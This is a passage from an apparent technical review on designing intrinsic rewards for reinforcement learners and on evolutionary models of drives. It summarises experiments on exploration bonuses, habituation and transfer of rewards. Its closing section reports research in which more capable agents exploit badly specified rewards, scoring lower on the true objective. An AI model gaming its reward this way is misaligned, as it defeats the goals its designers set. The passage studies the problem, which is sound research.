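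Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards on a Q-learner. Each reward depended on whether the learner had just eaten and on the state of the boxes, but not on the learner's position. For each reward, they tried several learning rates and rates of random action and kept the best result.

They ran the search under two conditions. In the *constant* condition, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the *step* condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life.

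| State of the learner and the boxes | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
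| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a half-open box has a higher reward than any other state in which the learner is hungry. In the step condition the reward is −0.01 rather than −0.05, and that difference is enough to make the learner open boxes. It does so for 10,000 steps without finding any food, which Singh and colleagues describe as play. When food appears, the learner already knows where the boxes are and how to open them, so it eats at a nearly constant rate from then on. At that point, a learner with the evaluation objective still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

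The searched reward also produces a better routine, in which the learner runs back and forth and eats from both boxes. With the evaluation objective, the learner tends to wait beside one box until the box closes, even though that takes ten steps on average and walking to the other box usually takes fewer.

Too much reward for play lowered the score. Some candidate rewards kept both boxes open even longer, but the learner did not take the time to eat. Singh and colleagues found a similar balance in their 2009 search, which used a world with food and water where a thirsty learner could not eat. The best reward gave a hungry learner an extra penalty of 0.04 for also being thirsty, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than none. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, the learner drank often and ate too little.

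The mild penalty for hunger also speeds up exploration. The entries in the learner's Q-table start close to zero. Suppose each hungry step gives a reward of −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first time the learner tries an action, its entry falls to about −0.005. The entries for untried actions are still near zero, so those actions now look better, and the learner tries them next. This effect is called *optimistic initialisation* because the starting values are higher than the rewards the learner actually gets.

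The best version of the evaluation objective used the same effect, with a hunger penalty of 0.005 in the constant condition and 0.01 in the step condition. A version that gave exactly zero for hunger could not use this effect, and Singh and colleagues think this is why it did much worse. Part of the gain from a searched reward can therefore come from its effect on exploration, regardless of how it rewards boxes.

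Singh and colleagues identify the short life as the main limitation in this experiment. In an unchanging world, a learner with enough time and a suitable learning method would find the best policy using the evaluation objective as its reward. They also explain why potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, would not adequately replace the reward for opening boxes. Shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values in the Q-table, which experience gradually erases. In the step condition, the learner would have to keep opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps before the habit became useful.

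### Bonuses that fade

Another way to find a reward for exploration is to ask what an ideal learner would do and then look for a cheaper way to get similar behaviour. An ideal *Bayesian* learner starts with a probability for every world it might be in and updates these probabilities after each observation. When it plans, it also considers what it might find out. Writing b for its current beliefs and b′ for its beliefs after the next observation, the value of an action is

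$$Q^*(s,b,a) = \sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,R_b(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',b',a')\,\big]$$

Here R_b and P_b are the reward and the transition probabilities, averaged over the worlds the learner thinks possible. An action can be valuable because it leads to b′, where the learner knows more and can choose better. But the learner would have to plan for every set of beliefs it might come to hold. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, call this intractable in all but very restricted cases.

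A common shortcut replaces b′ with b. The learner still updates its beliefs after each real step, but it plans as if no action would change them, so it has no reason to explore.

Kolter and Ng compensate with a bonus of β/(n + 1) for an action the learner has taken n times in the same state. They prove that, with high probability, a learner with a suitable β performs nearly as well as the ideal one after a number of steps that is at most polynomial in the quantities that describe the problem. The proof assumes that the learner knows the reward and has independent beliefs about each action in each state.

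This bonus fades faster than an earlier one proportional to 1/√n. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, attributes the difference to the standard the learner has to meet. It also reports Kolter and Ng's proof that a bonus fading faster than 1/√n can leave a learner short of the best policy for the real world for an unlimited number of steps. The ideal Bayesian learner can fall short in this way too, because it may stop testing the option that is in fact best if it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain. How fast a bonus should fade therefore depends on whether the designer wants the best policy for the real world or the best use of what the learner knows.

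A count of past tries is a crude measure of ignorance, because experience in one place may be informative about another. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, used the spread of the learner's beliefs instead:

$$\hat R_b(s,a) = \beta_R\,\sigma_{R_b(s,a)} + \beta_P\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_{P_b(s' \mid s,a)}}$$

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the learner's beliefs about the reward and about each transition probability, so they measure the learner's uncertainty rather than the world's randomness. A learner that is sure a coin is fair gets no bonus for tossing it. If the learner knows that each action always has the same result, trying an action once removes its bonus.

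The proof that this works relies on optimism. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far the truth is likely to be from the learner's average belief. A large enough bonus covers that gap, so the learner probably overestimates what it can achieve and does not overlook a good option. As it learns more, both the bonus and the overestimate shrink. Sorg and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner acts nearly optimally in the real world on all but a limited number of steps.

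When the learner's beliefs about each action are independent, this bonus shrinks as 1/√n, like the earlier one. Sorg concludes that the earlier bonus can also be seen as compensating for the planning shortcut, although its designers did not derive it that way.

Sorg tested the bonuses on a chain of five states. One action moves the learner forward and gives a reward of 1 at the far end, while the other returns it to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. One time in five, the learner gets the result of the action it didn't choose. The scores are totals over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 trials.

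| What the learner must find out | No bonus | Kolter and Ng's bonus | 1/√n bonus | Spread of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of each action in each state | 3,078 | 3,430 | 3,462 | 3,465 |
| How often each action slips | 3,257 | 3,642 | 3,642 | 3,637 |
| One slip rate for both actions | 3,642 | 3,645 | 3,645 | 3,645 |

A learner that knew the chain perfectly would average 3,677. All the learners in the table use the same planning shortcut, but it barely hurts their performance in the bottom row, where there is little left to learn. The benefit of the bonus therefore depends on what the learner knows as well as how it plans.

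The three bonuses perform almost equally well on the chain. Sorg found a much larger difference in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in a dark 4 × 4 cave. The learner has one arrow to kill a monster and dies if it walks into the monster or a pit. Smells and breezes warn that a neighbouring square is dangerous but don't reveal which one. Each game takes place in a new cave, so the learner has to reason from these clues.

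With a bonus for the spread of its beliefs, the learner averaged 0.508 per game, compared with about 0.29 for either count-based bonus and 0.266 for no bonus. A large count-based bonus made it turn in circles, where it was safe but learned nothing. Even with the belief-based bonus, the learner sometimes kept looking for pits after it had located the monster.

These bonuses fade as the learner becomes certain, leaving it to pursue the designer's goal. The reward for opening boxes does not fade, and neither does the recency reward that kept the learner searching for hidden worms. Singh and colleagues point out that what psychologists call intrinsic rewards are as lasting as hunger. A lasting drive can help when the world changes, but it also keeps influencing a learner that has nothing left to discover.

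Fading solves only part of this problem, because Kolter and Ng's bonus shrinks as the learner gains experience, not as it gets better at planning. If the learner began to plan like the ideal Bayesian one while it still knew little, it would already account for the value of information. The bonus would count that value twice and could make the learner explore too much.

### Habituation and comparison

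People get used to improvements in their lives, and they compare what they have with what they want. Both tendencies can make them unhappy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether such tendencies could nevertheless help a learner do well. They gave a Q-learner the reward

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r-\rho)$$

where r is the reward from the task and the evaluation objective is the total of r over the learner's life. The second term represents habituation, because the same food gives less reward once the learner expects it. The third compares r with a fixed aspiration level ρ.

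Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, each with a range of aspiration levels, in 100 versions of each gridworld. They also tuned the learning rate and how often the learner acted at random, but started every Q-table at zero. The learner gained 1 point for each step on the food square and lost 1 for each step on a poisoned one. The table gives the average score for the best reward of each type.

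| World | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, learner can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, food sends learner to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, food sends learner to a random square | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

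Comparison helps much as the hunger penalty does in the box world. In the first world, the best aspiration level was 0.9, so every ordinary square fell short of it. Visited squares acquired negative values, so the learner moved on to unvisited ones.

This benefit is hard to credit to a new reward, because a designer could have produced the same behaviour by changing the learner's starting values. With only the comparison term, f is the task reward minus a constant, multiplied by a positive weight. Sorg allowed shifts of this kind in the baseline for Fish-or-Bait. For a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate, subtracting ρ from every reward has the same effect as starting every entry in the table at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 90 in the first world. This equivalence is exact when the aspiration level is also fixed. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting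 values, but that may hold only for the values they tested.

Habituation instead subtracts an amount that depends on what the learner has come to expect. It was most useful when the food moved. In a four-square example, a learner with only the task reward eventually assigns a value of 100 to staying at the food, so it is slow to leave the square after the food has gone. An aspiration level of 0.95 lowers that value to 5, and adding habituation lowers it to 1.04, so the learner leaves the empty square much sooner.

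In the larger grid, habituation helped correct a problem with comparison: the learner with only the comparison term sometimes came to avoid the food. Dubey and colleagues traced this in a simpler version where eating always sent the learner back to the start. Each return lowered the value the learner assigned to the starting squares, until it took long detours around the food. Habituation limited the decline because it rewards outcomes that are better than expected, such as getting zero when the learner expects something bad. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life also helped.

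Dubey and colleagues suggest that evolution could have favoured these features regardless of an agent's constraints, because they speed up learning. Economists had earlier derived similar features from limits on perception. However, slow learning is also a limitation, and the gridworld experiments varied the environment but kept the same basic learner. Dubey's team chose a simple Q-learner partly to see whether such a reward could make up for its poor exploration. The experiments therefore cannot show that the benefit is independent of the learner's limits.

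Their best evidence on this question comes from *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. With ten options and 5,000 choices, a learner with only the task reward scored 4,384. Adding a fixed aspiration level raised the score to 4,649, and adding one that increased during the first 200 choices raised it to 4,796. UCB, a standard method that explores better, scored 4,876 without any aspiration level. It adds √(2 ln t / N) to the average payoff of an option chosen N times in t choices, which leads it to test neglected options.

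When all ten options gave almost the same reward, comparison lowered the reward the learner experienced without changing its score. When the options' rewards drifted throughout the learner's lifetime, the learner scored 32,220 with the task reward alone, 30,880 with a fixed aspiration level, and 34,609 with a steadily rising one.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the payoffs halfway through, and the learners with aspiration levels then did better than UCB. UCB explores well when payoffs stay the same, but the standard version can't detect that its old averages are out of date.

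## Why evolution would reward means as well as ends

In the simulations so far, limited learners often scored higher when their reward differed from the evaluation objective. Economists have reached a similar conclusion about people and animals by reasoning about evolution. Real animals want food, sex and safety for their own sake, although if natural selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants, the simplest design would seem to be an animal that wants descendants and values the rest only as a means to them. Singh and colleagues mention rats that crossed electrified grids to explore new places, and hungry rats that explored instead of eating.

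Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an individual that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted only descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also wants some of the means of producing them. The strength of these wants, which economists call *utility*, corresponds to intrinsic reward, and descendants correspond to the evaluation objective.

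### A choice made with poor information

In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to get. The individual survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between occasions. The individual gets an unreliable signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn each signal into an estimate, p̂ or q̂.

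Success is worth 1 to the individual and failure 0. Accepting is worth an extra y, whatever happens afterwards. This y is the drive. If y is zero, the individual eats only because it thinks eating will help it reproduce, and if y is positive, it also enjoys the food. It accepts when

$$y + \hat p > \hat q$$

Individuals whose y leads to more successes come to dominate the population. The best y satisfies

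$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p - q \;\big|\; \hat p - \hat q = -y\,\big] = 0$$

The individual should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If this is already true whenever the estimates are equal, the best y is zero. Otherwise, a drive can correct the error.

In one of the paper's examples, rejecting always gives a 1/3 chance of success, but the individual's estimate of this chance is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of success from accepting is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the individual observes it exactly. When the two chances look equal to the individual, accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best drive is y = 1/3, which raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An individual that knew the true value of rejecting would reach about 55.6% with no drive, so the drive makes up for a little under half of the loss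 from poor information.

The size of a drive therefore reflects only the part of an option's value that the individual misjudges. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate drive for courtship. Only errors in close decisions matter, because a small push changes nothing when one choice looks far better. So evolution can favour a push towards something the individual overrates on average, if the individual underrates it when the decision is close.

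### Why the knowledge stays divided

Saying that evolution "knows" something is shorthand for saying that past selection has built it into inherited traits. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can easily adjust a taste. If individuals differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection will favour those who eat the right amount, however complicated the link between eating carrots and having offspring. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error.

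The individual also can't learn all this for itself, because a lifetime is too short to find out which nutrients lead to healthy births, or that famine can follow generations of plenty. The economist Arthur Robson had made the related argument in 2001 that descendants arrive too rarely for an individual to learn much from them, so it learns faster if it also values nearer goals. The learner in the fishing world had the same difficulty with its first few fish.

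The individual knows things that change too quickly for selection to build into inherited traits, such as where the herds are this year. Ideally, it would revise its beliefs about famine slowly and its beliefs about migration quickly, but in the model it has only one rule for both. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they argue that any real mind still has far fewer rules than the situations it faces.

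They use this to explain temptation. People who judge a hunting trip too dangerous are often right, but people who think it safe to skip an available meal may badly underestimate the risk of famine. A drive that makes it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten overrides the second judgment without also pushing people into dangerous hunts. This is why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

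### Snakes and mushrooms

A drive would be less necessary if people could correct their mistakes through experience. Samuelson and Swinkels compare two dangers to show when they can't. Suppose snakes in a swamp fatally bite 1 in 1,000 of the people who enter it, and the rest notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest seriously ill.

The mushroom is twice as deadly per encounter as the swamp, but survivors nearly always learn to stop eating it. Someone who crosses the swamp 100 times has about a 90% chance of surviving, so 100 safe crossings are hardly evidence that there are no snakes. The chance of surviving 2,000 crossings is about 14%.

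If people could talk themselves out of fearing snakes, many would do so on weak evidence of safety. A useful fear therefore has to persist even when a person becomes confident that a swamp is safe. Selection shaped this fear in ancestors whose confidence was a poor guide to danger, so it also persists in people whose confidence is justified, for example because an expert has identified the snake as harmless.

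### Combining two kinds of knowledge

In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, drives reduce mistakes but usually don't eliminate them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, identify conditions under which a drive and the individual's own knowledge combine perfectly. In their model, evolution has information s about things that stay the same for many generations, such as the value of food, and the individual has information t about its surroundings, such as where the food is.

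If the individual also knew s, it would only need to want offspring. If its wants could depend on every detail of t, evolution could fix the right action for every situation and the individual would have nothing to work out. Rayo and Robson consider neither case realistic for humans. They instead assume that s shapes what the individual wants and that the individual uses t to decide how to get it.

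They prove that combining a desire for offspring with a suitable drive then leads to the best choice given both s and t. The proof requires that higher values of s and t both indicate a higher value of some unknown state of the world, and that a higher state makes it worth doing more of every action. It also requires that actions have diminishing returns and that doing more of one doesn't make another less worthwhile.

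In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between an action x and the ideal action σ. One can think of x as how much to eat. Evolution's estimate of the ideal is s, with error variance v_s, and the individual's own estimate is t, with error variance v_t. The errors are independent. The best choice is an average of s and t that gives more weight to the more accurate estimate, and the individual makes that choice if it maximises the expected value of

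$$U = -(x-\sigma)^2 - \frac{v_t}{v_s}\,(x-s)^2$$

The first term is fitness and the second is the drive, which pulls the individual towards what worked for its ancestors. If the individual's estimate and evolution's are equally accurate, the individual settles halfway between them. The drive weakens as the individual's estimate improves relative to evolution's.

Rayo and Robson give the example of a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers there worry more about polar bears than rivers, even though rivers are a greater danger overall because hikers meet so many more of them. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so a strong inherited fear seldom keeps them from doing anything worthwhile. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether a crossing is safe depends on conditions they can see.

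### When the individual learns more

Both models predict that individuals with better information should evolve weaker drives. In a 2014 revision of their paper, Rayo and Robson argue that the strength of a preference depends on how little the individual knows about the outcome's significance. This agrees with the conjecture that the benefit of special rewards vanishes as a learner's limits are lifted.

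Samuelson and Swinkels show that the rule has exceptions. In one example, an individual with no useful information needs a drive of at least 1, so that it always accepts. Perfect information about the option lowers the best drive only to 2/3, because the individual still knows nothing useful about rejecting. They also construct a case where only the better-informed of two individuals needs a drive.

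These predictions are about what evolves over generations. In both models, an individual that learns more during its life keeps the drive it was born with. In Samuelson and Swinkels' first example, suppose an individual with a drive of 1/3 discovers that rejecting always gives a 1/3 chance of success. It now accepts every time, however bad the option is. In Rayo and Robson's example, suppose both variances start at 1 and the individual's falls to 1/9. The old drive still pulls it halfway towards s. The table gives the consequences.

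| Individual | Chance of success (Samuelson and Swinkels' example) | Average squared error (Rayo and Robson's example) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor information, no drive | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Poor information, best drive | 52.5% | 0.50 |
| Better information, old drive | 50.0% | 0.28 |
| Better information, no drive | 55.6% | 0.11 |
| Better information, new best drive | 55.6% | 0.10 |

In both examples, the better-informed individual would do better without its old drive. If it keeps the drive, learning more lowers its chance of success in the first example but still cuts its error by almost half in the second. The theory doesn't establish in general whether an outdated drive makes learning harmful or only reduces its benefit.

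### Whether the premises hold

The models treat the individual's ability to form beliefs as fixed while its drives evolve. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that drives fill gaps in prediction but object that Samuelson and Swinkels leave out memory. In their own simulation, creatures chose between two actions and initially underestimated the first. When only the drive evolved, it reached an average of 0.88. When beliefs also began to evolve, 150 steps after the drive did, the drive still reached 0.84.

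Korb and Brumley conclude that better prediction cannot remove a drive that evolved first. The evidence for this is weak, because creatures whose beliefs were accurate from the start and did not evolve also ended up with a drive of 0.74, even though they had no error to correct. The chances of success stayed constant during each run, so any drive large enough to change a creature's choice would have worked equally well, and nothing kept the drive small.

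The models also assume that evolution's information is still correct, which it often isn't. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of an urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which made sense when starvation was likely. Rayo and Robson say contraception may have stopped drives from working as they once did. Contraception also shows that better understanding does not always bring people closer to evolution's objective. People who understand reproduction can satisfy a drive for sex without having children, because the drive makes sex an end in itself.

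Beliefs can override a drive in both models. In Samuelson and Swinkels' formula, the individual rejects the option if it thinks rejecting is better by more than y. The drive remains, so a dieter may avoid a steakhouse even when certain of ordering the salad. Some drives, such as the urge to blink, are too strong to override for long. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because people have almost never had reliable information that not blinking was a good idea.

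They also warn against overriding drives too readily. A strong feeling can be evidence of what worked in the past. For example, a pregnant woman's distaste for certain foods may protect the fetus from toxins she has never heard of. The individuals in their model never use their own feelings as evidence in this way.

The snake example may also overstate how much of a drive is inborn. Rayo and Robson cite experiments in which monkeys had no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learned to fear them by watching a frightened monkey. It was much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way. Monkeys may therefore inherit a readiness to learn the fear rather than the fear itself.

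### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated the evolution of drives without scoring the creatures. The creatures move around a plane, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each creature inherits two reward weights from its parent, one for food and one for movement, with small random changes. It starts with an untrained neural network and learns to get reward during its life.

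The weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, food had a positive weight in all five runs, usually above 4. Movement had a strongly positive weight in two runs and a slightly negative one in the other three. A negative movement weight saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a positive one gets newborns moving before they have eaten, but they point out that it could also disrupt a creature that has already learned to forage.

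Selection shaped the weights much less when food was easy to get. In a smaller world with the same food supply, creatures lived about 19 times as long. The food weight stayed small there, and the movement weight showed no clear trend. When food was concentrated in the centre, hardly any reward evolved.

In other runs, the researchers added a poor food that gave a fifth of the usual energy. Its weight varied from negative to positive, while the weight for normal food stayed firmly positive. They also tried a poisonous food that cost energy, and its weight was positive in most runs. These foods plausibly mattered too little for selection to keep their weights from drifting. If so, the existence of a drive doesn't by itself show that it makes up for a limitation.

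A newer simulation partly tests the snake argument. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated prey that inherited a reward weight for seeing predators. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a negative weight, which amounts to fear. In the other two, most were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to one another. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators were better at catching them.

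The researchers then replaced the predators with pits that drained energy but often didn't kill. No fear of pits evolved, and the weight for seeing one became positive in all five runs they reported. This fits the idea that inborn fear is most useful for dangers that individuals don't survive to learn from. But food also tended to collect around the pits, so the creatures had a good reason to approach them.

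None of these creatures could want descendants as such, so the simulations don't test whether valuing means works better than valuing only the end. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes experiments that could help test this by rewarding agents directly for the survival and reproduction of those who share their genes. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, also evolve rewards, but select for rewards that agents can learn to satisfy, not for survival or offspring.

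In all the models above, drives stay the same for life, but evolution could produce drives that change with age. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for schedules that varied three extra rewards during training: for having an effect on the world, for visiting new places and for being near the goal. The best schedules put most weight on novelty early in training. On a task with a locked door, the best of four search methods raised the average score from 0.668 to 0.744. On a second task, one method raised it from 0.871 to 0.902, but two others produced schedules that scored only 0.266. These schedules depend on how long the learner has been training, so they don't adjust if it learns unusually quickly or slowly.

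## What happens when the reward stays the same and the learner improves

The individuals in the economists' models keep the drives they were born with, however much they learn. Engineers do the same thing when they reuse an old reward with a better planner. Most of the experiments described so far don't cover this case, because the researchers searched for a new reward whenever they changed the learner.

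When the learner improves, its old reward can become harmless. In the Dark Room, for example, a learner that remembered how it had entered would receive almost no penalty for poor prediction, because its errors there would average out. This follows from how Sorg and colleagues defined the penalty, but they did not test it.

The old reward can also reduce performance. In Rayo and Robson's example, the individual that gained better information and kept its old drive made smaller errors than before, but larger ones than it would have made without the drive.

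In the worst case, the learner uses its new abilities to do something that the evaluation objective penalizes. The foraging worlds can't show this, because their objective only counts worms and the score can't fall below zero. Showing it requires an objective that measures damage as well as missed opportunities.

A better learner generally comes closer to the behaviour that would earn the most intrinsic reward, so predicting the outcome requires knowing what that behaviour is. The outer search doesn't identify it, because the search selects a reward based on what a limited learner does with it, and that learner may never come close to maximising the reward.

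### A calculation with the hidden worm

This example is a calculation, not a reported experiment. It uses the reward that Sorg and colleagues found for the learner that couldn't see the worm, with a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency. Suppose a new learner gets this reward, always sees the worm and plans perfectly, so it foresees how its own moves will change the recency reward. The original planner didn't foresee this.

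An action that the learner last took c steps ago earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/c). If the typical gap between repeats rises from 10 steps to 20, the value in brackets rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Over eight steps, the extra reward is

$$0.989 \times 0.05 \times 8 \approx 0.40$$

Eating a worm earns the learner 0.147, so this extra variety is worth more than two worms. Even a perfect forager needs six or seven steps to reach and eat each worm. The learner will skip a worm if doing so lets it double its gaps for eight steps.

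The gaps of 10 and 20 steps are only illustrative, but two complete routines can be compared exactly. The first is perfect foraging, which takes 6.33 steps per worm on average. The forager often returns to the same corridor after 12 or 14 steps, so it repeats many actions fairly soon.

In the other routine, the learner tours the grid without eating. The grid has nine squares and the learner has five actions, which makes 45 combinations, or 44 without eating the worm. Every open move can be undone by the opposite move, and every other action leaves the learner where it is, so one route can use all 44 combinations once before repeating any.

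| Routine | Food reward per step | Recency reward per step | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foraging | 0.023 | 0.929 | 0.952 |
| Tour without eating | 0 | 0.967 | 0.967 |

The learner earns more by never eating than by foraging perfectly. This calculation measures the gaps as the old learner did, by its position, its hunger and whether it is on the worm. The new learner always sees the worm, so its record might also distinguish between worm locations. If it does, the forager's total rises to about 0.960, which is still less than the tour earns.

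Under the best plan, the learner could still eat a worm whenever the tour passed one, but it would eat less than a perfect forager, which gets about seven worms in 44 steps. The old learner needed a large weight on recency to overcome its false expectation of food, but the new learner has no such expectation, so the same weight only reduces how much it eats.

In this case, keeping the same reward loses performance but does no active harm. The result also depends on how the learner improves. The calculation doesn't cover a planner that still treats the current recency rewards as fixed, and such a planner might behave differently.

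### Rewards that suit one learner

Reward designers often change the learner without meaning to test whether the reward still works. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked whether a reward that works well with one learning method also works with another. They used a version of the food and water world from Singh and colleagues' 2009 search. A thirsty learner can't eat in this world, and performance is measured by the number of steps on which the learner isn't hungry.

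Each candidate reward assigned one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues removed some that clearly encoded the wrong task, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learners with each candidate, ranked the candidates by score, and repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the four comparisons, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. A reward's rank with one learner therefore gave almost no information about its rank with another.

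Some of this disagreement could come from noise among thousands of mediocre rewards, but noise is less likely to explain the results for the best rewards. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for one learner with the top three for another, using 1,000 trials for each. The first learner did significantly better with its own best reward in 16 of 18 such comparisons.

In their most extreme case, the reward was 0.1 when the learner was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes of training, learners with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed on about 94,000 steps, compared with only about 13,000 for learners with a discount factor of 0.99. A higher discount factor makes a learner more far-sighted, so this looks like a case where improving the learner made an old reward fail. But a higher discount factor can also slow learning, and the researchers chose this reward because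 the difference was so large.

The best rewards fit the idea that a far-sighted learner needs less help. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for being fed, regardless of thirst, which is the evaluation objective rescaled and shifted by a constant. At a discount factor of 0.5, the best reward also gave less for being fed when the learner was thirsty.

Booth and colleagues then compared Q-learning with the neural-network methods PPO, A2C and DDQN. This time they ranked 107 rewards that human experts had designed. PPO and A2C, which are closely related, were the only pair whose rankings had a correlation above 0.2. The best reward for both was the evaluation objective itself. With another reward, DDQN averaged 232,055 and A2C averaged 107 in the first set of trials, and the difference remained significant in 30 further trials.

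### What the experts designed

The experts were 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning method and its settings for the same task. They tried about four rewards on average. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward to their learner.

The researchers tested for overfitting indirectly, by discarding each participant's learner and trying all of that person's rewards with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted the final reward as overfitted if an earlier one scored at least 20,000 points higher with any of the three algorithms. For example, one participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

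Someone who made a bad final choice would also meet this criterion. Meeting it doesn't show that the submitted reward was better with the participant's own learner. The 68% figure is weaker evidence of fitting rewards to a learner than the computational experiments, where the researchers measured both sides of the comparison.

Another result from the same study is more direct evidence of what a stronger learner would do. Booth and colleagues gave the submitted rewards to value iteration, which calculates nearly optimal behaviour from full knowledge of the world. They compared the resulting score with the score from the evaluation objective. For 16 of the 30 experts, the submitted reward led to worse behaviour in at least some arrangements of food and water.

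One expert's reward was −0.05 when the learner was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. This worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. When they were in opposite corners, the best plan was to stay hungry near the water and collect 0.5 on every step. Value iteration finds this plan, but a learner too weak to discover it might still have wandered over to the food.

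Most experts had chosen their values by judging how good each condition was, without considering how reward adds up over time. Their rewards were therefore faulty from the start, and nobody had optimised them to make up for a particular weakness in the learner. These cases show that good planning can expose a fault in a reward, but they don't show that every reward that compensates for a limitation is faulty.

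### Rewards that carry over

Zheng and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the rewards they trained by gradient ascent. One of their worlds contained three objects, whose values stayed fixed within a lifetime but changed between lifetimes. Object A could be worth anything from −1 to 1, B was never worth more than 0, and C was never worth less than 0. A good learner should therefore ignore B, try A and C, and then keep returning to the better one.

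The researchers trained the reward on learners that used an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy directly using a value estimate. The reward also helped new Q-learners, agents with left swapped for right and up for down, and agents with four additional diagonal moves.

Zheng and colleagues say the reward still worked when the actions changed because it rewarded changes in the agent's state, not the actions that caused them. The agent was still rewarded for reaching object C when it had to take a different action to get there. Two methods that transferred a learned policy instead of a reward did badly when the actions were reversed, because the old policy still chose the actions that had worked before.

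However, RL², one of those methods, did better than the learned reward when nothing about the agent changed. A transferred policy is useful immediately, while a new agent with a transferred reward starts by behaving randomly and has to learn.

The training procedure probably also helped. The reward had to work for many agents that started from random policies, in many lifetimes with different object values. Much of what it encoded was information about the world, such as the fact that B is never worth collecting, which can help any learner that lacks it. Booth and colleagues' rewards had only four constants, and all their learners could already learn the task from the evaluation objective. Those rewards could therefore improve mostly the details of learning, which differ from method to method.

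The two studies also measured different things. Booth and colleagues asked whether rewards kept their ranks, while Zheng and colleagues asked whether one reward still helped. A reward could fall far down the ranking and still be better than the evaluation objective, so the results would be compatible even if the methods had been the same.

The new learners in Zheng and colleagues' tests were different from the old ones but not clearly stronger. As in most reinforcement learning, neither the old nor the new learners could carry a record of what each object was worth from one episode to the next. The reward supplied this memory because it came from a recurrent neural network that took the agent's whole life as input, and a Q-learner needed that memory as much as an actor-critic learner did.

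A stronger learner might have trouble with the reward learned in another of the worlds, where the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. That reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's choices less fixed and helped it adapt. A learner that could switch immediately after a swap would gain nothing from this preparation and would lose score in the episodes before the swap. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a learner.

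### Stronger learners and sudden changes

Improvement can make a reward harmful, and the clearest evidence comes from research on badly specified rewards. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which more capable agents exploited such rewards more, sometimes with sharp transitions. The experiments varied model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were pursuing but scored lower on the evaluation objective.

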